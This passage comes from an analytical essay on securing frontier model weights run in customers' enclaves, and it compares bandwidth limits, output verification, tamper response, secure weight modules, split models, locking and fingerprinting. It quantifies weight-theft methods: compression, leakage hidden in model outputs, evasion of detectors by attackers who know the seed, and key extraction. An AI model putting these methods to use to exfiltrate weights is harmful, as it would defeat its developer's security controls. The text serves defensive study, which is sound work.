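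Gloria Z considers a harder case, in which countries use enclaves to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The inspected party has physical access to the chips and may be a state, so the most likely attacks are those that manufacturers exclude from their threat models. Gloria Z calls extracting keys from the memory connection "relatively low-hanging fruit" in that situation.

A state could also pressure the chip maker. Whoever controls a manufacturer's certification keys can approve false attestations for any program, without owning a genuine chip. Gloria Z therefore thinks it is probably unacceptable to depend only on manufacturers in one country, and sees the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem. Outsiders can inspect published software and build it themselves, but they cannot easily check that a factory made a chip according to its design.

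Gloria Z still argues for developing enclaves and suggests ways to reduce this dependence. Projects such as OpenTitan publish security chip designs that anyone can examine. Several organisations could share the power to certify keys, so that none could forge an attestation alone. A chip could also derive its identity from tiny random differences in its silicon, so that the manufacturer would not have to install a secret key. None of these measures would stop someone from tapping the memory connection.

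A treaty would also need enclaves to show that a computer is running nothing undeclared. An attestation shows what one virtual machine is running, but the same computer could run another that nobody has declared. Gloria Z calculates that if a data centre with 10,000 accelerators hid 1 percent of its capacity, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a threshold in one proposed treaty. A developer that only wants to keep its weights secret can ignore the undeclared machine, provided the key broker never sends that machine a key.

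Hurst and Gloria Z begin by considering the attacker, whereas companies selling enclaves tend to begin with the customer. In *How Model Owners Can Deploy Closed-Weight Models Without Fearing IP Theft*, Gururaj (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 68 percent of organisations said model owners were reluctant to install proprietary models on customers' premises. Gururaj works for Fortanix, which sells a product to overcome this reluctance. NVIDIA similarly says that the model provider "retains exclusive control" of weights on a customer's premises, and says in *Confidential Computing for AI* that even administrators with full privileges cannot reach the model.

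These claims are reasonable if they refer to administrators working through software, but too strong if a developer takes them to cover everything a building's owner can do. NVIDIA's own threat model contradicts that broader reading. Gururaj also acknowledges, later in the text, that enclaves are not immune to side channels or hardware flaws and that determined attackers may exploit undiscovered weaknesses, so a model owner would still have reason to fear theft.

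## Ways to limit the loss when an enclave breaks

Some measures lower the chance that a thief who breaks an enclave gets a full copy of the weights, some make the copy less useful, and some only help the developer respond afterwards. Researchers designed many of these measures for the developer's own data centre, and those work less well in a building the suspected thief owns.

### Limits on outgoing data

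Model weights are much larger than most secrets, which helps the defender because an intruder has to move terabytes to steal them. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first posted in 2024, proposes capping the total data that leaves the servers running a model. With a low enough cap, even an intruder who controls all those servers could not send the weights over the network in a useful time.

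The transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabyte per second it takes two million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

These times assume that the thief sends the file as it is. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can compress weights 16 to 100 times, far more than companies do for normal use, because the thief can accept a slow and costly restoration afterwards.

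| What leaves the building | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23 days |
| Model compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 35 hours |
| Model compressed 100 times | 20 gigabytes | under 3 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Weight-decryption key | 32 bytes | under a microsecond | 32 microseconds |

The evidence is stronger for compressing weights 16 times than for compressing them 100 times. At about 16 times, a model with 1.5 billion weights fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at a milder compression, though Brown and colleagues did much less to restore it. For the highest compression ratios, they checked only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the restored model worked. A developer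 should still base its data rate limit on the compressed size. For a theft to take 23 days at 16 times compression, the limit has to be about 60 kilobytes per second.

The defender can compress the service's output too. At 1 megabyte per second, a service can send roughly 480,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second without compression. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used small models tuned to different topics to compress chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their size without losing any information. The same service would then need about 90 kilobytes per second. At that rate, sending out the 125-gigabyte copy would take 16 days instead of 35 hours. The method works only if the computers at both ends get exactly the same results from the same model, because tiny numerical differences between them can make the text impossible to decode.

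Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic expected to tighten them until even an attacker who had compromised much else would find it very difficult to take the weights out unnoticed. The draft SL5 standard goes further and calls for hardware to enforce the limits, on the assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

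### When the encrypted file is already outside

A bandwidth limit works only if the thief has to move the whole model over the limited connection. In the bank's launch, the encrypted model file is already on the bank's storage, so a thief needs to extract only the 32-byte key, and no usable limit would delay that.

The developer could deliver the encrypted file straight into a restricted room and allow no copies outside it. But the bank owns the building's cables and could bypass a limit the developer had set in software. Such a limit is therefore most useful in the developer's own data centre, where it lowers the chance of a complete theft. It may also reduce how much a thief gets, because staff who notice the transfer partway through can stop it. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

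### Checking answers for hidden data

A service has to send answers to its users, so an intruder who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Brown and colleagues modelled this for a service the size of GPT-4's, with a model of 1.8 trillion weights and a thief who controls 200,000 user accounts. Under their assumptions, the theft would take about 16 years through text alone, or about six months if the thief first compressed the weights by a factor of 32. If each user also received one image a day, the compressed theft would take less than four days, because images carry much more data. A developer can reduce this risk by generating images on separate servers that do not hold the language model's weights.

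A slow theft helps the defender only if somebody is looking for it. The six-month theft would succeed about 83 percent of the time if the chance of detection were 0.1 percent each day, and about 15 percent of the time if it were 1 percent.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect weight theft by checking a model's answers. A model picks each token partly at random, but the random choices come from a seed, a number that lets another computer reproduce them. A trusted server can repeat a request with the same seed and check whether the answer matches. Rounding differences between machines change a few tokens even when nobody has interfered, so the checker has to estimate which changes rounding could plausibly explain.

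On a model with 30 billion weights, this left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide data in, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing an uncompressed one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, open models would probably have caught up on most public measures. But a thief who first compressed the model by a factor of 16 would need about 13 days.

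Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, turned the earlier method into an alarm that sounds at the first token it rates as dangerous, and it went off on nearly all the honest traffic. Their own detector adds up weak evidence over many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, however long it runs. It caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

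Attackers who knew the seed did better, and on some models they could leak a few hundredths of a bit per token without detection over the test's 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the 2-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a 32-byte key would take only about 8,500. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates could slow the theft of weights enough, but would not protect small secrets.

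The check also requires a trusted server to receive users' requests so that it can repeat them. A bank that runs a model in-house to keep its data on site may not allow that.

### Guards and proofs of location

Bandwidth limits do not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so Redwood Research imagines a data centre with thick concrete walls, shielding against radio signals and a single entrance. Equipment that went in would never come out. Guards would search staff as they left, and people inside would work in groups of five and watch one another. The proposal gives a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to defeat this physical security, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. These are guesses by someone who says he is not a security expert, and they concern a site that the developer controls.

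For hardware elsewhere, a developer may want proof of where a machine is, and one way to get it is to time the machine's replies. A server at a known place sends the machine a fresh random number, and the machine signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond shows that the signer is at most 150 kilometres from the server.

A location proof would expose an uncompromised machine that someone had moved to another continent, but it would not distinguish the bank's data centre from a warehouse across the city. It also locates the signing key rather than the original machine, so a thief who has extracted the key can answer from a nearby computer. If the bank is the thief, the machine is already where it should be. Location proofs therefore lower the chance of theft by distant attackers who use second-hand servers, but they add little protection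 against the machine's owner.

### Hardware that erases its keys

Tamper response guards more directly against the hardware's owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes giving AI chips the key erasure used in hardware security modules such as the IBM 4758. A sealed enclosure would hold the accelerator, all its memory and a second processor that enforces rules. If someone tampered with it, the hardware would wipe its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

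An enclosure around the memory would stop attackers from simply placing a device on the memory connection, as the researchers did in TEE.fail. It would also have to cover the main processor's memory, because the researchers got the attestation key from there.

Another design makes decryption depend on the physical enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes enclosures whose small manufacturing variations determine a secret number. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the number and decrypt what it holds. This protects the device even when it is switched off and has no battery. While running, the device needs sensors that detect tampering and trigger deletion of the key and any decrypted data.

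Heat is an obstacle to all of these designs. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure could surround anything from one chip to a whole rack, but designers would have to adapt existing methods to the heat that accelerators produce. A larger enclosure protects more of the connections between chips but makes repairs harder, because a technician has to open it to replace a failed part.

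False alarms are also a risk. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trigger the alarm deliberately may be able to shut down a device when it is most needed. For a bank's chatbot, a shutdown is expensive but recoverable, because the developer can send the weights again. It is therefore better to erase weights too readily than not readily enough.

### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would combine tamper response with a much simpler computer. RAND proposed the idea in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes what building one would involve. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, who ranked the module eighth among the most important areas of work and ordinary confidential computing fourth.

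The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Its circuits would perform only the operations that inference needs and would lack the general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy data. One part of the memory would hold the weights, and a separate part would hold inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways would let the circuits use the weights in calculations but would not connect the weights to the output. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations.

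This would remove most of the software in which attackers find flaws. A simpler chip might also let engineers prove mathematically that the weights cannot leave, though such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor. But nobody can patch a circuit. If the flaw is in the fixed pathways, the manufacturer has to build new modules, so the developer depends almost entirely on getting the design right the first time.

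Gekker and colleagues report that leading firms estimate tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. That would be between January 2028 and July 2030, counting from the agenda's publication in July 2026. The complete module is "likely several years away" from production. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, though the paper discloses this and went through RAND's independent review.

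Even a perfect module would leak something through its answers. A customer can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original, so the module would at least reduce what a thief gets. Gekker and colleagues suggest hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, adding noise to its outputs and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they still consider the leak an open problem for many uses.

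### Splitting a model between two places

Putting the same model in two makers' enclaves nearly doubles the risk of a leak, but splitting the model between them makes losing all of it much less likely, at the expense of a higher risk of losing part. Suppose each design has a 5 percent chance of a break over two years, and the breaks are independent. If each enclave holds half of the layers, the chance of losing both halves is 0.25 percent, and the chance of losing at least one is 9.75 percent.

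It is doubtful that enclaves from different vendors would fail independently, since TEE.fail affected Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware. Splitting only the decryption key would help even less. Giving two brokers half the key each would protect against one corrupt administrator, but the enclave that runs the model would still need the whole key.

A developer could instead keep some of the model's layers on its own servers. This is the only arrangement here that gives the developer something like revocation, because the bank's layers do not work without the developer's. Unlike the Weight Custody Manifest, it does not depend on the thief's machine to erase anything. However, every token requires a round trip between the two sites. If each trip takes 20 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer is delayed by 20 seconds. The values sent between the sites also carry information about the bank's data, which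 the bank may have no right to share.

A thief may also be able to rebuild the missing part. Oesch and colleagues describe research that kept a few layers of a small model in an enclave and left the rest exposed. Developers often build such models from public ones, and TEESlice later showed that an attacker can use the public original to fill in much of what the enclave hides. TEESlice therefore separates the public and private parts before training. A frontier model has no public original, but a thief who controls the bank's part could record what goes into the missing layers and what comes out, then train substitutes. How well this would work on a frontier model is unclear and would depend on how many layers the developer kept.

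Some designs send the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator and have the enclave check the results. Slalom, one such system, can detect wrong answers and hide the user's inputs, but it exposes the weights to the accelerator, so it does not protect the model owner.

### Locked models

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of a model's most influential weights as the secret that unlocks it. The owner sets those weights to zero before distributing the file and restores them only for authorised use. Without them, accuracy on an image test with 100 categories fell to 1.02 percent, about the same as random guessing. Owners can also update the model by changing only the secret weights, without sending out the whole file again.

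The experiments used models such as BERT and ResNet, which are tiny compared with a frontier model. More importantly, Wang and colleagues assume that the enclave holding the secret stays secure. A thief who breaks that enclave gets the missing weights and can complete the file. The lock therefore adds little protection when an enclave breaks, because encryption already makes a copied file useless to someone without the key.

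The lock also may not keep the model secret from someone who watches it run. Oesch and colleagues distinguish between copying the locked file, recovering usable weights and continuing to query the device. A lock may prevent the first but not the other two, as the attack on the earlier HPNN scheme showed. A thief who can query the model enough times can also train an imitation without breaking the lock.

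### Fingerprints for each customer

A developer can mark each customer's copy of the weights slightly differently, so that it can later identify the source of a leak. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in the weights of one layer, which is enough to record when and where the copy was made available. Calculating the mark took a tenth of a second. They could still read the message without errors after training the model further, so a thief who only adapts the model would probably not erase it.

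They did not test whether the mark survives a thief who tries to remove it, or one who compares copies from two customers to find the differences. Oesch and colleagues list the second attack among those that a good fingerprint must survive. A damaged mark could also point to the wrong customer, and a developer that acted on it would accuse an innocent bank.

Fingerprints help only after a leak, and only if the developer can examine the stolen copy, as Mistral could with Miqu. If the fingerprint identifies the site the copy came from, the developer can stop supplying that site, which protects its next model. Customers who know their copies are marked also have a reason to guard them, so fingerprints may deter some leaks.

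### Sending out less valuable models

The simplest way to limit the loss is for a developer to keep its strongest model on its own servers and supply only older or smaller ones to customers' enclaves. This does not prevent theft, but it reduces the harm by an amount that does not depend on any hardware.

In the earlier invented example, open models were four months behind, and a leak on the day of release did $400 million of added harm. If the developer waits three months before supplying the model, a leak on the first day of supply does $100 million of added harm. Waiting four months reduces the added harm to zero.

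By then, though, the customer can download an equally good model for free, which removes much of the reason to buy this one. A developer therefore has to choose a shorter delay, after which the model is still somewhat better than the open ones and a leak would still do some harm. The delay should be longer for a model that is good at hacking, because open models lag further behind in that area.

A more elaborate version lets a weak model consult a strong one. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Haiku, the smaller model, attempt a problem and then ask Claude Opus, the larger, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, so only ten bits had to leave the strong model's servers. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. They suggest limiting bandwidth more strictly for stronger models and letting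 the strongest give only yes-or-no answers.

These results overstate how well the method would work, because Opus had the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have in practice. Much of the gain came from Haiku checking its work, since it did nearly as well on many tests when it answered its own questions. The method also would not work for a bank that must keep its data in-house, because the strong model has to see the problem.

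Outside evaluators have easier options than keeping a permanent copy of the weights. They can use the weights for a short session, which reduces the time at risk, or run their tests at the developer's site. Redwood Research suggests placing approved researchers' servers next to the model's data centre, with limits on what can leave either. An enclave could then prove to the evaluators which model and program they are testing. If someone broke the enclave, the evaluators might get a false result, but the weights would still be behind the developer's other defences. The developer could repeat the test after a TCB recovery to replace the false result.

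### The measures compared

When a model runs in a bank's building, most of the measures its developer can adopt now either reduce the value at risk or help after the enclave breaks. The stronger hardware does not exist yet, and bandwidth limits work best where the developer controls the cables.

| Measure | Lowers the chance of theft? | Shrinks what is taken? | Helps afterwards? | Main weakness |
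|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limit | Yes, at a site the developer controls | Sometimes, if staff stop the transfer | No | Fails if the encrypted file is already outside |
| Checking answers | Yes, for large thefts | Sometimes, if staff stop the leak | Yes, by revealing a compromised server | Small secrets can still get out |
| Guarded site | Yes | No | No | Depends on who employs the guards |
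| Location proof | Somewhat, against distant thieves | No | No | Does not stop the machine's owner |
| Tamper response | Yes, against physical attacks | No | No | Not yet available for frontier accelerators |
| Secure weight module | Yes, probably by the most | Yes, to an imitation | No | Several years away; flaws in circuits are permanent |
| Half of the model in each of two enclaves | Yes, for the whole model | Yes, if only one breaks | No | The designs may share a weakness |
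| Some layers kept by the developer | Yes, for the whole model | Yes | Yes, since the developer can cut off its part | Slow, and a thief may train substitutes |
| Locked model | Little, if the enclave breaks | Only while the secret is safe | No | The enclave holds the secret |
| Fingerprint | Slightly, by deterrence | No | Yes, if the copy surfaces | Cannot stop private use |
| Older or smaller model | No | Yes | No | Less reason for the customer to buy |
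| Short evaluation session | Yes, by reducing the time at risk | No | No | Leftover encrypted copies extend the risk |
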